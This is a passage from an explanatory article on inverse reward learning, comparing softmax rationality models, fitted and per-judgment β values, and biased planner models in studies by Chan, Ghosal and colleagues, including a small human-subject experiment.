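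Their appendix contains an example of good predictions with a bad reward. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together without first imitating an optimal planner, the inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet in new mazes with the same rewards, this version predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that imitated an optimal planner first. The planner and the reward can both be wrong in ways that cancel out, so together they still predict the right actions.

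### Biases that make preferences easier to see

If an observer knows how someone plans, that person's biases can make her behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether or not she cares a lot about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake first, which reveals her preference.

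Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If one person values A 1 unit more than B and another values it 3 units more, a perfect maximiser always chooses A in both cases. With β = 1, softmax chooses A 73% of the time for the first person and 95% for the second, so an observer who knows β and sees enough choices can work out the difference in value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has a related result about people who are still learning. If a learner's average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero, an observer is guaranteed to learn only which action is best. If the learner approaches a softmax policy, the observer can also estimate how much better that action is than the others.

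Chan and colleagues measured how much biased behaviour reveals about rewards in small simulated tasks with ten states and 64 possible rewards. They compared fully rational planners with eight kinds of biased or noisy planner, and always gave the observer the correct model of the planner. Seven of the eight kinds were more informative than rational planning at some level of bias, and the exception was a planner that counted gains and losses unequally. For many kinds, extreme levels of bias made inference worse, so the result does not show that biases usually help.

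In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 44% for those who planned five. For drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the probability was 25%, no better than a guess, because these drivers behaved similarly under all four rewards.

These gains depend on a suitable model. When Chan and colleagues' observer modelled people with other biases as softmax with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than keeping the initial probabilities. In one of their grid worlds, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because she never considers a larger one further away. The softmax observer concludes that the two rewards are about equally valuable, the same mistake as in the hidden-payoff example.

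The observer did not need exactly the right model to avoid most of the damage to its inferences. In many cases, it did better than softmax when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength. It also did better than softmax when it treated a fixed planning depth as steep discounting, or the reverse. However, the β of 10 may account for part of softmax's poor results, because a high β makes an observer very confident about each choice.

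### Fitting β to the person

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a softmax model infers rewards better with a fitted β. Simulated people first acted on four known rewards. The observer chose the β that best explained their behaviour, then used it to infer an unknown reward. Compared with a default β of 1, the fitted value improved inferences about short-sighted people and people who focus on the most intense moment of an experience, but not about people who overestimate or underestimate their chances.

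A fitted β can help in the hidden-payoff example. Suppose that 95% of the time, a one-step planner takes a sure +2 over a path that everyone knows gives −1 and then +10. This is the worse choice, so the best-fitting non-negative β is zero. If the later reward is instead an unknown x, an observer with β = 0 learns nothing from the same choice, as he should. But because he uses the same β for the decisions she makes well, he also learns nothing when she chooses between receiving x or 2 immediately, although that choice is very informative.

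This may partly explain why fitted softmax often did much worse than an observer who knew the exact bias. Ghosal and colleagues also found that softmax could fit extremely short-sighted behaviour almost perfectly with many different rewards, so a good fit did not show which reward was right. Softmax did not fit extremely optimistic or pessimistic behaviour well with any reward.

They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If x = 10 and the woman takes the sure +2, softmax gives her choice a probability of 33% at β = 0.1 and 0.09% at β = 1. At the higher β, a single mistake makes the observer almost certain that x is not 10. If she makes no mistakes, a low β only makes the observer learn more slowly, because the true reward still explains her choices at least as well as any other.

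### Adjusting β for each judgment

A fitted β still gives every choice the same reliability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* changes β from one judgment to the next when learning a reward from people's preferences between AI outputs. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a judgment, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

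where θ is the value of D at which β reaches one half and k controls how sharply it changes. Judgments that look biased get a β close to zero and have little effect on the learned reward.

The experiments used questions designed to trigger biases, and the simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger data set, a language model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed β.

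A fixed β fails here because the answer with the most labels in its favour has the higher best-fitting reward at every positive β. If three quarters of the labels favour one answer, the other gets a higher reward only if the labels supporting it have an average β more than three times that of the rest. The method therefore relies on the language model to overrule the majority of the annotators.

Its success therefore depends on whether the language model recognises the bias. On the 21 kinds of bias where the language model's accuracy was above 85%, training with the adjusted β raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. On the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The language model was also given 20 labelled examples of each bias, which showed where its judgments had to be reversed. The results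 show that reliable information about biased judgments can correct a reward model, but the labels were simulated, so they don't show that the method recovers what real annotators want.

### Evidence from real people

Testing reward inference on people is difficult because nobody can observe their true rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that people's answers may also be biased if they are asked what they want. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the rewards. For each of five reward functions, seven people demonstrated routes, using controls that sometimes slipped, and compared pairs of routes. For each reward function, the observer fitted β on the other four. The fitted β gave better inferences than the default from the demonstrations and did no worse on the comparisons, which people found easy.

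This small study is direct evidence that a better human model can improve reward inference from real people, but the better model was still softmax. None of the work described so far on bounded planners or the BPD shows such an improvement for a general reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the BPD on reward inference, and Kim and colleagues had no true rewards to compare with their inferred ones.

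The evidence is slightly better for goals, which are a simple kind of reward. Cundy and Filan identified the targets of real Wikispeedia players more accurately when they added familiar routines to a softmax model. The tests on real people did not establish that replanning agents or inferred planning budgets have an advantage over softmax.

Researchers could extend the study by Ghosal and colleagues to test the other models directly. They would ask people to pursue assigned rewards at various distances, fit each model's parameters on some of the tasks, and use the fitted model to infer the reward from the rest. The comparison would be most informative if some of the larger rewards were several steps away, where a limit on planning depth should matter most. Participants might not fully adopt the assigned rewards, but this would affect all the models.
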